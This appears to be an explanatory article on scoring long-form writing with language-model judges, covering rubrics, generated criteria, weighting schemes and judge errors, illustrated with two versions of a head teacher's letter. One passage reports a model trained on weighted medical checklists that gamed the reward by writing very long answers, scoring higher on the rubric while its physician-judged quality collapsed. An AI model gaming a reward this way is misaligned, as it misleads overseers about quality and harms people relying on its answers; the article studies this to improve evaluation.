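*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines that remedy with several others in a system called RULERS. A model turns a rubric written by people into 20 checklist items grouped by trait, with rules for the evidence each item needs. The system then locks this version and uses it for every text, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.

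The judge marks each item 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. If a trait has five items and they score 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text earns 6 of 10 possible points. On a scale from 1 to 5, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, which rounds to 3.

For each trait, the judge must also quote sentences from the text, and the system checks that the quotes appear there. A single sentence can show a grammatical error, but assessing organisation takes a passage, and assessing tone takes a general remark supported by examples. If no quotation could settle a criterion, the system lowers its confidence or asks for human review.

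In the last stage, called calibration, the system uses 200 human-scored texts to learn how to convert the judge's results into the scores people would give. It also matches the spread of human scores, so if people gave the top mark to 5% of essays, the system will give it to about 5%.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with a judge that reads the rubric and gives one score. They measured agreement with human scores with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

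| Texts | One direct score | Direct score after calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because both methods in it have learned from the same human scores. RULERS keeps a large lead on the essays but only a small one on the summaries and data texts. This comparison still favours RULERS somewhat, because its calibration can learn how much each trait matters to human markers, while the direct method's calibration has only one number to learn from.

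The quotations seem to add little to the agreement. Without them, kappa on the students' essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68, which is within the margin of error, and it fell by between 0.02 and 0.05 on the other three sets. The quotations are mainly useful for letting a person check where a score came from. They do not guarantee that the judge has understood the text. For example, a judge could accurately quote "We regret any inconvenience" from text A as evidence of a warm tone.

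The judges in these tests were all models from 2024, and the texts were much shorter than a report or a novel. The results are good evidence for fixing the rubric and calibrating the judge on essays, but it's less clear how much either would help with long-form writing.

### Comparing whole texts instead

Supporters of comparative judgement would do without the scales. They build on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's idea that people are better at comparing things than at marking each one against set criteria, as the English examination board AQA summarises it in its guide *Comparative Judgement*. A judge picks the better of two essays and moves on to another pair. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. On this view, a parent can easily tell which of two letters is better but has no natural way to decide whether a letter's tone is a 3 or a 4.

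In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon reported that two people comparing pieces of creative writing agree about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Both work for No More Marking, which sells this kind of assessment. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, the company first had AI mark essays against a rubric and found the results underwhelming. But Christodoulou and Wheadon give no figure for rubric scoring on the same essays. Agreement rates also depend on which pieces are paired, since almost anyone can choose between a very good essay and a very bad one.

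HelloBench offers some indirect support for judging a text as a whole. The last of its five questions about a story is whether the story is flawless. Que and colleagues estimated how much each question contributed to the students' overall scores, and this one got the largest weight, 26 out of 100. The more specific questions apparently missed something, although the students could see their answers to all five when they gave their overall scores.

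People who use rubrics can reply that judges still apply criteria when they compare whole texts. In a Belgian study that Mroczkowski reviews, judges compared academic essays after reading a description of good academic writing. Almost 70% of the reasons they gave related directly to that description, but some judges paid more attention to structure and others to how the writer defined the problem. A rubric makes such differences explicit, so graders can argue about them. Writers can also use its separate scores to see what to fix. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan its long texts and write them a paragraph at a time, its average quality score hardly changed, but breadth and depth rose from 78.1 to 83.1 and clarity fell from 93.8 to 89.6.

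A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best letter is good enough to send. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark that scored stories from 0 to 10 before switching to comparing pairs. A model's rating can now change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmarks into an index, stopped updating its data for this benchmark because the new ratings have no fixed scale.

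The main advantage of a static rubric is that scores on different tasks share one scale. On LongBench-Write, GPT-4o's quality score was 94.6 for requests of under 500 words and 85.3 for those of 4,000 words or more. All requests were scored on the same six dimensions, so harder criteria can't explain the drop. On HelloBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.7 on open-ended questions and 31.3 on summaries, but the two tasks had different items, and those for summaries may have been harder to meet. Even with a static rubric, scores are comparable only if the judge is equally strict on every task, and a judge may well be stricter with a long article than with a short letter.

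## Generating criteria for each task with a model

A static rubric for school letters can't include criteria specific to one letter's subject, such as a music programme, and few people have time to write new criteria for every letter. A language model can write them in seconds. This model, called the generator, may also be the judge and may have written some of the texts.

### From a request to a set of criteria

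Like a person writing a checklist, the generator first takes the requirements stated in the request and then infers what the request leaves out. It can draw only on the request, any material that comes with it, and its training, so the criteria it infers will probably fit the needs of parents in general better than those of parents at this school.

*Support Vector Rubrics* prompts its simplest generator to sketch a strong answer and list the most likely ways to fail before writing any criteria. A failure such as "The decision comes after three paragraphs of figures" suggests a more specific criterion than "The letter is clear". The prompt also forbids the model to answer the request itself. A generator that wrote its own answer first might turn its own choices into requirements.

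A model drafting criteria follows the same rules as a person writing a checklist by hand. It also helps to decide whether a program or a model will check each criterion. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of generated rubrics, separates criteria that a program can check, such as word count, from those that need a model, such as tone. If a model will score tone on a scale, the generator also has to describe each level of the scale.

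Some of the draft criteria will usually overlap. For example, "Uses the supplied figures" and "Supports the decision with data" would reward text A twice for the same thing. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for revising a rubric after grading errors, filters out proposed changes that repeat or contradict an existing rule, add an unrelated requirement, or depend on the topic or wording of one response.

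Evaluators have to save the criteria and use the same set for every text they compare. If the model generated a new set for each text, the texts could be judged by different criteria. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library, treats generating, refining and scoring as separate stages, which makes it easier to inspect the list before scoring starts.

### WritingBench: five criteria for every task

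The best-known example for long-form writing is *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei et al., 2025). Its first version had 1,239 tasks in 100 categories, including patents, legal opinions, podcast scripts and novel outlines. Two models drafted the requests. Thirty trained people then collected source material, such as financial statements and legal templates, and five experts revised the requests to fit it.

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for not using static criteria:

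- **Domain.** General criteria miss what matters in specialised writing, such as technical documentation.
- **Stated requirements.** General criteria do not cover the style, format or length that a particular request asks for.
- **Source material.** General criteria cannot show whether a text uses the supplied data properly or continues a supplied story consistently.

The reason about source material applies most directly to the head teacher's letter, because a general content scale doesn't list the figures the letter should use. But these are all reasons to fit criteria to the task, which a person could also do. A rubric for each genre would solve much of the domain problem. A single general criterion, "Follows every stated requirement", would cover style, format and length, although the judge would then have to find the requirements itself.

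The WritingBench prompt asks the generator for exactly five strict criteria. Each has a name, a description and a descriptor for each of five score bands: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. The judge takes one criterion at a time, gives a whole number from 1 to 10 and justifies it by pointing to specific passages. The text's score is the plain average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

Wu and colleagues chose five criteria because many other evaluations use about that many, but five doesn't suit every task. A generator may have to pad the list for a slogan and merge requirements for a long report.

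For the head teacher's letter, a generator might write the five criteria below. The table gives the top and bottom descriptors for each, with scores that a judge might give the two letters.

| Criterion | Descriptor for 1–2 | Descriptor for 9–10 | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the figures | Ignores or misstates the supplied figures | Uses all the supplied figures accurately to explain the decision | 10 | 4 |
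| Background covered | Gives no reason for the closure | Explains the shortfall, its causes and the alternatives considered | 9 | 5 |
| Length | Far from 900 words | Within 10% of 900 words | 10 | 10 |
| Decision stated plainly at the start | Leaves parents to work out the decision | States the decision in plain words in the first paragraph | 4 | 9 |
| Loss acknowledged | Shows no regret | Names what pupils will lose and addresses parents directly | 4 | 8 |
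| **Average** | | | **7.4** | **7.2** |

Text A wins narrowly, although readers prefer B. The generator wrote two criteria for what parents care about, on which B leads by nine points, but it also wrote two about information, on which A leads by ten. Each of the five criteria looks reasonable by itself, and a person checking the list might well approve it. The list also omits the loaned instruments, which the request never mentioned.

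A program should check whether a response meets its length limits. Wu and colleagues say their method is less precise when a task has several length limits, and they recommend adding rule-based checks. One of their examples asks for four advertising lines for a pet grooming salon, each with its own word limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro's main slogan had six words instead of 10 to 15, and the other three lines were also too short, all of which a simple word count would have caught.

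### A small judge to cut the cost

A judge that scores five criteria separately has to read the task and the text five times. In the conference version of *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues cut the benchmark to 1,000 tasks, which average 1,699 tokens (pieces of words) each. To grade one writing model, the judge reads about 8.5 million tokens of tasks, plus the texts the model wrote.

To make scoring cheaper, Wu and colleagues trained a small judge model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They used 50,000 examples for the first version and about 155,000 for the conference version, where the larger Claude 3.7 supplied the scores. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the small judge without paying for each call. Its scores matched people's preferences nearly as often as those of the best large judge in their first test.

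But the tasks and criteria in the later training set came from WritingBench, and some of the responses came from the models that the benchmark ranks. The small judge was therefore trained on the kind of material it would later grade, so its performance on WritingBench is weaker evidence of how it would apply new criteria to a letter from outside the benchmark.

### What the generator sees

A generator's criteria depend heavily on what it reads before writing them. These are some that it might write for the head teacher's letter.

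| What the generator reads | A criterion it might write | Where the criterion comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Uses the supplied budget figures" | The request mentions the figures |
| The request and a model letter | "Thanks the music staff by name" | The model letter does so |
| The request and text A | "Presents the figures in a logical order" | Text A has a lot of figures |
| The request and both texts | "States the decision in the first paragraph" | The two texts differ on this |

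WritingBench and TICK both generate criteria from the request and its source material. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model turns an instruction into yes/no questions, and the score is the share that the response passes. Because the model can write the criteria before any responses exist, nobody can bend them towards a particular response, and the same criteria apply to every response.

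The main risk is that the criteria only repeat the request. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user wanted a beautiful, poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data, some ancient Indian history and something on the role of young people. Of the six checklist questions printed in the paper for this task, five restate those requirements and the sixth asks whether the structure is clear and logical. None asks whether the historical references are relevant to the argument, although irrelevant references are probably the first thing a reader would notice.

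Each WildBench checklist has five to ten questions. Lin and colleagues combined drafts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so that the list would depend less on one model's preferences, and then reviewed the result by hand. The judge uses the questions as guidance, describes the response's strengths and weaknesses, and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10 rather than a score for each question. The checklists only slightly raised the correlation between these marks and a ranking of models based on people's votes, from 0.905 to 0.925. That comparison is about whole models, so it does not show how much a checklist helps a judge choose between two particular essays.

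A reference text gives the generator information missing from the request. For example, a model letter that explains how to return a loaned instrument would show the generator that parents need this information. When the task has a fairly definite answer, as in the meeting summaries that Yu and colleagues tested, criteria generated with a reference can work much better than criteria generated from the question alone. But a reference also contains choices that its author could easily have made differently. The prompt in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, therefore describes the reference as one example of a good response and says that other good responses should still pass. This may help, but the generator still has to distinguish necessary features from optional ones.

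A generator can also learn what readers prefer before it sees the task. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) distinguishes generators trained for the job from general models that follow a prompt. One of the trained generators it lists learned from people's preferences between research reports. Such a model could learn, for instance, that readers dislike a late conclusion, even when the request doesn't mention it. But someone has to collect the preferences first, and what readers want from a research report may not apply to a letter.

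### Criteria written from the answer itself

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also show the criteria generator the answer to be assessed. For each question-answer pair, this trained model writes about eight criteria, each with a scale from 0 to 5. A second model then scores the answer on each criterion, explains the score, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer.

This approach makes sense for feedback. If text A leaves the decision until late, a criterion about that is more useful to its author than a general one about organisation. In Du, Zuo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 applied the same criterion to both versions of each answer and rated 73% of the rewritten answers better than the originals and 7% worse.

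People rated the generated criteria as more relevant than a static list of nine dimensions (3.97 to 3.33 on a five-point scale) and slightly better at covering the likely faults (4.24 to 4.03). But the static list was the same for every question, so much of the advantage could come from the model reading the question rather than the answer. The test can't separate the two effects.

Generating criteria from the answer itself is a serious problem when comparing texts, because the criteria can be fitted to that answer. If text A contains many figures, the model may write a criterion that rewards figures. It may instead base a criterion on A's worst fault, which A is bound to fail. Either way, the score depends partly on which features of A the model picked out. If text B is then scored on its own criteria, an 8 for A and an 8 for B no longer mean the same thing.

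Du, Zuo and colleagues measured how much the criteria change from one answer to another. They took 180 questions with several answers each and compared the words in the names of the criteria. For two answers to the same question, 37% of the distinct words appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9% when the generator wrote criteria twice from the question alone. The researchers present this as a strength because it shows that the criteria respond to the answer. For anyone who wants to rank the answers, it also shows how much the basis for judging them differs. The measure covers only the names, so the scales for each criterion may vary more or less. The questions were mainly mathematics and other reasoning problems, and the researchers leave long-form writing to future work.

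A generator could write one shared list of criteria from a few letters that won't be graded, then apply it to text A and text B. The criteria would reflect how such letters tend to differ, and the generator could not fit them to either text. This requires extra texts, but a model can write them with little compute.

### People choose the dimensions and a model fills them in

Generators can also drift away from what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found this a risk when a model writes criteria from scratch, so they fixed the broad dimensions by hand. Their benchmark has 100 research questions from 22 fields for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Their grading method, RACE, works in four steps:

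1. People set four dimensions for every task: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.
2. A model reads the task and proposes a weight for each dimension. It does this several times, and the method averages the results.
3. The model writes specific criteria within each dimension, with weights that add up to 1.
4. The judge scores the report and a reference report on every criterion, and the method combines the scores using both sets of weights.

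The final score compares the two totals:

final score = 100 × report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

A report whose total matches the reference's gets 50. If the report's total is 7.2 and the reference's is 8.0, the score is 100 × 7.2/(7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4. The reference serves only to help the judge distinguish better reports from worse ones, because in early trials judges gave high marks to nearly every report they read without a reference. The generator doesn't use the reference to write the criteria.

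Du, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full version agreed with human experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports. Agreement fell to 68.3% with fixed criteria instead of generated ones, and to 66.6% without the reference. Removing all the weights hardly changed it (71.1%). The test used four reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks, which gives only 300 pairs, so a gap of three percentage points is weak evidence for generated criteria. The small effect of the weights is a little surprising, since they can easily decide a close case like the head teacher's two letters.

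*DeepResearchEval* (2026) keeps four general dimensions similar to RACE's, but also lets the model add one to three of its own for each task. For the head teacher's letter, the model might add "consideration for families". The added dimensions can cover qualities that the designers didn't foresee, but they give the designers less control than fixed dimensions do. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10 to two decimal places, which is almost certainly finer than it can judge reliably.

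Neither hybrid removes the generator's preferences. In RACE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and scored the reports. A research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference reports and also ranked first. People's average scores for four of the agents followed almost the same pattern as RACE's, so the ranking is probably sound. In the conference version of WritingBench, Claude 3.7 wrote the criteria and its scores were used to train the small judge, and the two versions of Claude 3.7 ranked first and second. They may well have been the best writers, but the result would be more convincing if another company's model had generated the criteria.

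### Cost, speed and comparability

Generating criteria with a model is cheap compared with paying experts to write them. The model can write the list for each task in a benchmark in one or a few calls, and the same list then applies to every text that answers the task. Most of the remaining cost is grading.

The cost of grading with generated criteria varies widely. Lin and colleagues graded a model on all 1,024 WildBench tasks in ten minutes for $5, or about half a cent per task. RACE cost $0.13 per task with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, $0.47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.04 with the smaller o4-mini, which agreed with the experts almost as often as Gemini did. RACE costs more partly because the judge reads two long reports and scores each on many criteria. These prices date from 2024 and 2025, and they don't include human review of the generated criteria, which both WildBench and the later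 version of WritingBench used.

When criteria are generated for each task, scores on different tasks lose the common scale that a static rubric provides. Two models that write the same letter can still be compared fairly because they are graded on the same criteria, but one model's scores for letters can't be compared fairly with its scores for stories.

Wu and colleagues make scores partly comparable across tasks by sorting the criteria into types. Two people labelled each criterion as being about style, format, length or none of these, so scores on all the length criteria, for example, can be averaged across tasks. In the conference version, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7.2 on style criteria and 6.0 on length criteria. Comparing these two scores still assumes that the generated style and length criteria were equally strict.

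Updating the generator causes a similar problem over time. The changelog in X-PLUG's *WritingBench* code repository (2025) lists new tasks, new criteria, a new scoring prompt and a new recommended judge seven weeks after the benchmark's release. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55 in the first version of the paper and 7.70 in the conference version, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 6.35 to 4.42. These drops came from changes to the benchmark rather than to the models, whose order hardly changed, so a WritingBench score means little without the version. Because the changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the drop came from the new criteria.

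Keeping every part of a benchmark fixed also causes problems. For a run in September 2026, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used a newer judge, GPT-5.5, but kept RACE's original criteria, weights and reference reports from April 2025. As agents improve, those references become too easy to beat, and RACE's formula then reduces the differences between scores. Against a reference total of 6.0, a report with 9.0 gets 60.0 and one with 9.5 gets 61.3. A benchmark's maintainers can replace the references or the criteria, but they should then grade a sample of old texts under both versions so that readers can see how much of any change in scores comes from the new version.

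## Turning criteria into a score

Most rubrics combine the scores on separate criteria with a weighted average, which simplifies to this when the weights add up to 1:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score on one criterion and each w is its weight.

Suppose a second judge, who avoids the ends of the scale, scores the head teacher's two letters on the same five generated criteria. The last column gives weights a parent might choose.

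| Criterion | Text A | Text B | Equal weights | A parent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the figures | 9 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Background covered | 9 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Length | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Decision stated plainly at the start | 5 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss acknowledged | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Letter A wins by 7.2 to 7.0 with equal weights, but letter B wins by 7.3 to 6.1 with the parent's weights. Even a good list of criteria can therefore lead to the wrong choice if the weights are wrong. Starting from equal weights, moving 0.04 of the weight from the figures to the decision is enough to put B ahead.

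### What the average assumes

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that a weighted average assumes criteria contribute to quality independently and linearly. Independence means a point on one criterion is worth the same whatever the text scores on the others. That isn't true of the letter, because the figures help a parent who already knows about the closure but get in the way of one who is still looking for the decision. Linearity means every step up a scale is worth the same, so going from 2 to 4 for acknowledging the loss counts as much as going from 8 to 10.

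The average also lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. A's three-point lead on the figures cancels B's three-point lead on stating the decision, although few parents would accept that trade.

People's overall ratings don't quite follow a weighted average of their criterion scores. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) compared the weighted average with a more flexible model, which assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. The flexible model predicted Tripadvisor users' overall hotel ratings better in every dataset they tested, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. They also studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and found that nearly 16% of decisions would change under a simplified model of the conference's decisions if all reviewers combined their criterion scores in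 the same way. Parents probably also combine criteria differently from one another, so there may be no single correct set of weights for the letter.

As the LongBench-Write scores showed, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If a judge's scores run from 2 to 10 for the figures but only from 6 to 8 for acknowledging the loss, the figures can change the total four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this imbalance can occur even when the judge correctly separates texts that meet a criterion from texts that don't. It proposes limiting each criterion's scores to the typical low and high for the texts being compared. Converting every score to pass or fail would also remove the imbalance, but it produces many ties.

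### When the weights matter

In experiments, changing the weights usually makes little difference. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and tried four ways of combining them. For each of the two judges, the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher changed by less than two percentage points. Removing the weights from RACE, the grading method in DeepResearch Bench, also made little difference.

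These results are compatible with the letter example because in most pairs one text is at least as good as the other on every criterion, so any weights give the same winner. Pan and colleagues counted such cases in HUMAINE, a set of 30,425 comparisons in which people judged two AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one system was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. People named the other system as the overall winner in less than 1% of these cases. The remaining comparisons were ties or conflicts, where weights could matter. Restricting each criterion's weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 756 comparisons, but with an error rate of 3.9%.

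An evaluator can check whether a verdict depends on the weights by trying a range of them. If each of the five criteria for the letter can be weighted between 0.1 and 0.4, A can win by as much as 1.6 points and B by as much as 1.2, so the rubric doesn't determine which is better. The head teacher has to choose narrower ranges and say so, or ask some parents. Asking for only a few comparisons is risky, though. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the weights using up to four of each person's earlier choices, 15% of the newly decided cases were wrong.

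It's also safer to let a program do the arithmetic. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact result on each criterion and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. With reasoning off, the models still named one in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a model made the same choice after the order was reversed, it had picked the answer that won on more criteria, a rule the prompt had forbidden. Three models with reasoning on made only two such errors in 9,720 judgments.

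### Must-have criteria and penalties

A must-have criterion stops a text from making up for a serious failure with other merits. The rubric multiplies the weighted average by a gate:

score = gate × weighted average

The gate is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a text fails if it gets less than half marks on any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

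Suppose the head teacher requires at least 6 for stating the decision at the start. Text A has a 5, so its overall score falls to 0, and B wins with 7.0. If the judge had given A a 6, A would have scored 7.4 and won. Because one point on a must-have criterion can change the winner, such a criterion works best when the judge can settle it by looking at a particular passage.

The best evidence for must-have criteria comes from training a model to score well on a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on weighted medical checklists. Its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write very long answers, in which the important advice was often hard to find. A test on the untrained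 model's answers shows why long answers scored well. Naming an extra item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then grouped the criteria and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss without any change to the wording. Their full method also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies. The full method reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's score.

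Training on a plain weighted sum didn't harm writing in the same way. Two model judges preferred the untrained model's writing to the trained model's less than 2% of the time. Grouping still raised the WritingBench score from 64.6 to 67.1. Medical advice has steps that an answer can't skip. Many kinds of writing have fewer, so must-have criteria are harder to justify for a story than for a letter announcing a closure.

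A penalty is a milder remedy, but its size is another weight. If the head teacher takes a point off A for burying the decision, B wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If the penalty is only 0.1, A still wins. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deducts 0.3 for a moderate violation and 0.5 for a critical one on high-risk tasks, and gives practical usefulness five times the usual weight on tasks about decisions. On financial research tasks, its scoring rules matched a human ranking of AI systems no better than plain pass/fail scoring, with a correlation of 0.883 for both.

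### Weighted points from a model answer

Yu and colleagues take points from a reference answer and weight each one 3, 2 or 1 according to its importance. The judge then scores each point 1 if the response covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it leaves it out. The overall score is the weighted average of these scores.

Suppose a model letter yields three weighted points: the date lessons stop (3), the reason for the closure (2) and thanks to the staff (1). A letter that gives the date, explains only part of the reason and doesn't thank the staff scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. A separate penalty for contradictions is calculated in the same way, so a letter with the wrong date would get a penalty of 3/6, or 0.5.

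Yu and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of tasks, including meeting summaries and questions about contracts. On all ten, scores from these points correlated better with the reference rankings than scores from a checklist written from the question alone. A general five-level rubric did better than the points on the contract questions, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.47. Adding a general three-level score with a small weight improved the results on seven sets, so the points seem to leave out something that a broader judgment includes.

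The weights added very little. On the meeting summaries, the correlation was 0.58 with the 3-2-1 weights, 0.59 with equal weights and 0.55 with random ones. But the test was unlikely to show much effect, because it left out the close pairs in which weights matter most. GPT-4o ranked ten responses to each task, and the researchers kept three that were well apart in the ranking, since model rankings of similar texts are unstable. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the rankings and agreed with more than 85% of them.

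### Scoring rules written as code

A program can apply rules that a weighted average can't express, such as "if the first paragraph doesn't state the decision, the score can't exceed 5". In ExecRubrics, a model translates each criterion into a Python function once, and the program then grades every text without a judge. In one of Dhole and colleagues' examples, a medical question mentions a penicillin allergy. The program can switch to separate checks, reward other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

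Dhole and colleagues tested how often each method gave the better response a higher score. Three models each wrote three versions of a program, with different access to language-processing tools in each version. The table compares these nine programs with GPT-5.5 judging without a rubric, and with Qwen3-30B answering yes or no to each criterion in words.

| Texts | Pairs | Criteria in words | Range of the nine programs | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
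|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 255 | 52% | 40% to 53% | 64% |
| General assistant answers | 300 | 62% | 58% to 75% | 79% |
| Arguments | 94 | 76% | 67% to 91% | 90% |

The best programs did better than the worded criteria, but they were chosen as the best of nine after the results were known. On the medical answers, even the best program was barely better than guessing. The choice of judge also explains some of the gap. When the smaller Qwen3-14B scored the same worded criteria for arguments from 1 to 10, it also got 90%, compared with 65% when it answered yes or no.

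Speed is the clearest advantage. The fastest set of programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, against 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B.

The programs also show exactly what they reward. GPT-5.5's program for grading arguments contains lists of words such as "because", "therefore" and "evidence". Good arguments often use these words, but a writer could also add them to a bad one, as Dhole and colleagues acknowledge. For now, code is better suited to combining scores than to judging whether a letter acknowledges a loss.

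### Removing criteria that don't separate texts

Long rubrics usually contain criteria that tell a grader very little. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to study test questions, offers a way to find them. It describes each student by an ability, and each question by its difficulty and its discrimination. Difficulty is the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how sharply the question separates weaker students from stronger ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues treat AI systems as the students and criteria as the questions. A common form of the model is

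P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance that a system meets the criterion, θ is the system's ability, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The information that the criterion provides about a system is a²P(1 − P). If a is 1, a criterion that the system has a 50% chance of meeting provides 0.25, while one it has a 95% chance of meeting provides less than 0.05. An item on spelling, which nearly every letter passes, would therefore be one of the first to go.

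CalibratedRubric starts by removing criteria on which judges often disagree. For example, if three judges are unanimous on 13 of 15 responses, the criterion scores (13 + 1) / (15 + 2), or 0.82, and just passes the strictest cut-off of 0.80. It then adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that provides the most new information, until the list reaches a chosen length.

For financial tasks about decisions, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked the systems about as well as 131 chosen at random. The standard was a correlation of 0.95 with a ranking based on other criteria from the same pool, so the result shows that a shorter list can reproduce a longer one's ranking, but not that either list matches what readers want. On creative tasks the advantage was smaller relative to the uncertainty, with an average correlation of 0.58 against 0.49 for random selection, and the researchers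 had only six systems to learn from.

Removing the criteria on which judges disagreed raised agreement with people on a set of legal tasks, from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. The item response model did not contribute to this rise. Some of it may reflect the remaining criteria being easier to judge. A criterion like "acknowledges the loss" might well be removed because judges find it hard, even though it is one of the reasons parents prefer text B.

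The item response model could remove that criterion too. It assumes that one main ability explains most of the results and estimates that ability from the rubric's own criteria. If most of the criteria reward information, systems that write like text A will look strong. A criterion that those systems fail and apparently weaker ones pass will then have negative discrimination, so the method will drop it as defective.

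Qian and colleagues found a related problem. When they selected revised criteria only by how well the criteria separated answers and how much judges agreed, 18% of the selected criteria were invalid for the task. Checking the meaning of the criteria first removed all the invalid ones. Accuracy stayed low, though, rising from 48% with the original criteria to 50% with both the meaning check and the selection step.

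### When the judge gets a criterion wrong

The scores that go into the formula can matter more than the formula. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers picked the answer that a person rated better on some criteria and worse on none. In 2,707 comparisons, this pick contradicted that person's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When the researchers used the average of the other three people's scores instead, the pick contradicted the person's choice 28.8% of the time.

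A model judge can make worse errors than this by relying on the wording of a criterion instead of reading the text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for signs of this reliance in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Four small models answered the HealthBench questions, and two of them also answered the ResearchRubrics questions. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion's wording alone.

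Because one verdict was much more common than the other, the fairest measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on passes and its accuracy on failures. Always guessing the same verdict would score 0.50. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on HealthBench, depending on which model had written the answers, and it also beat chance on ResearchRubrics. Longer criteria and criteria with words such as "not" and "fails" were more likely to get a negative verdict.

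This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A classifier could learn that "gives the correct dose" fails more often than "is polite". Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on HealthBench.

They first kept the question and criterion fixed and had another model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it. In 493 such pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. If the answers did meet or break the criterion as intended, the judge was right on about 60% of individual verdicts, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

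In the other test, Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, while the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because an answer can fail both versions. If one version is "recommends urgent care" and the other is "advises against urgent care", an answer that doesn't mention it meets neither. Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times.

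Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and today's best judges should do much better on these tests. But they still make mistakes on individual criteria, and judges in RubricBench also misapply criteria written by humans. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on pairs of answers from MultiPref where four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. In 16 of 45 valid trials, the model scored one answer as no worse than the other on any criterion.

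Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that each broke just one criterion, then asked judges to check the full list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged only the broken criterion in 27% of cases, and the older Llama 3.1 405B in 34%. The test is strict, since a judge that is right 90% of the time on each of ten criteria would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Showing the judges each criterion's broader heading raised the results to 31% and 37%.

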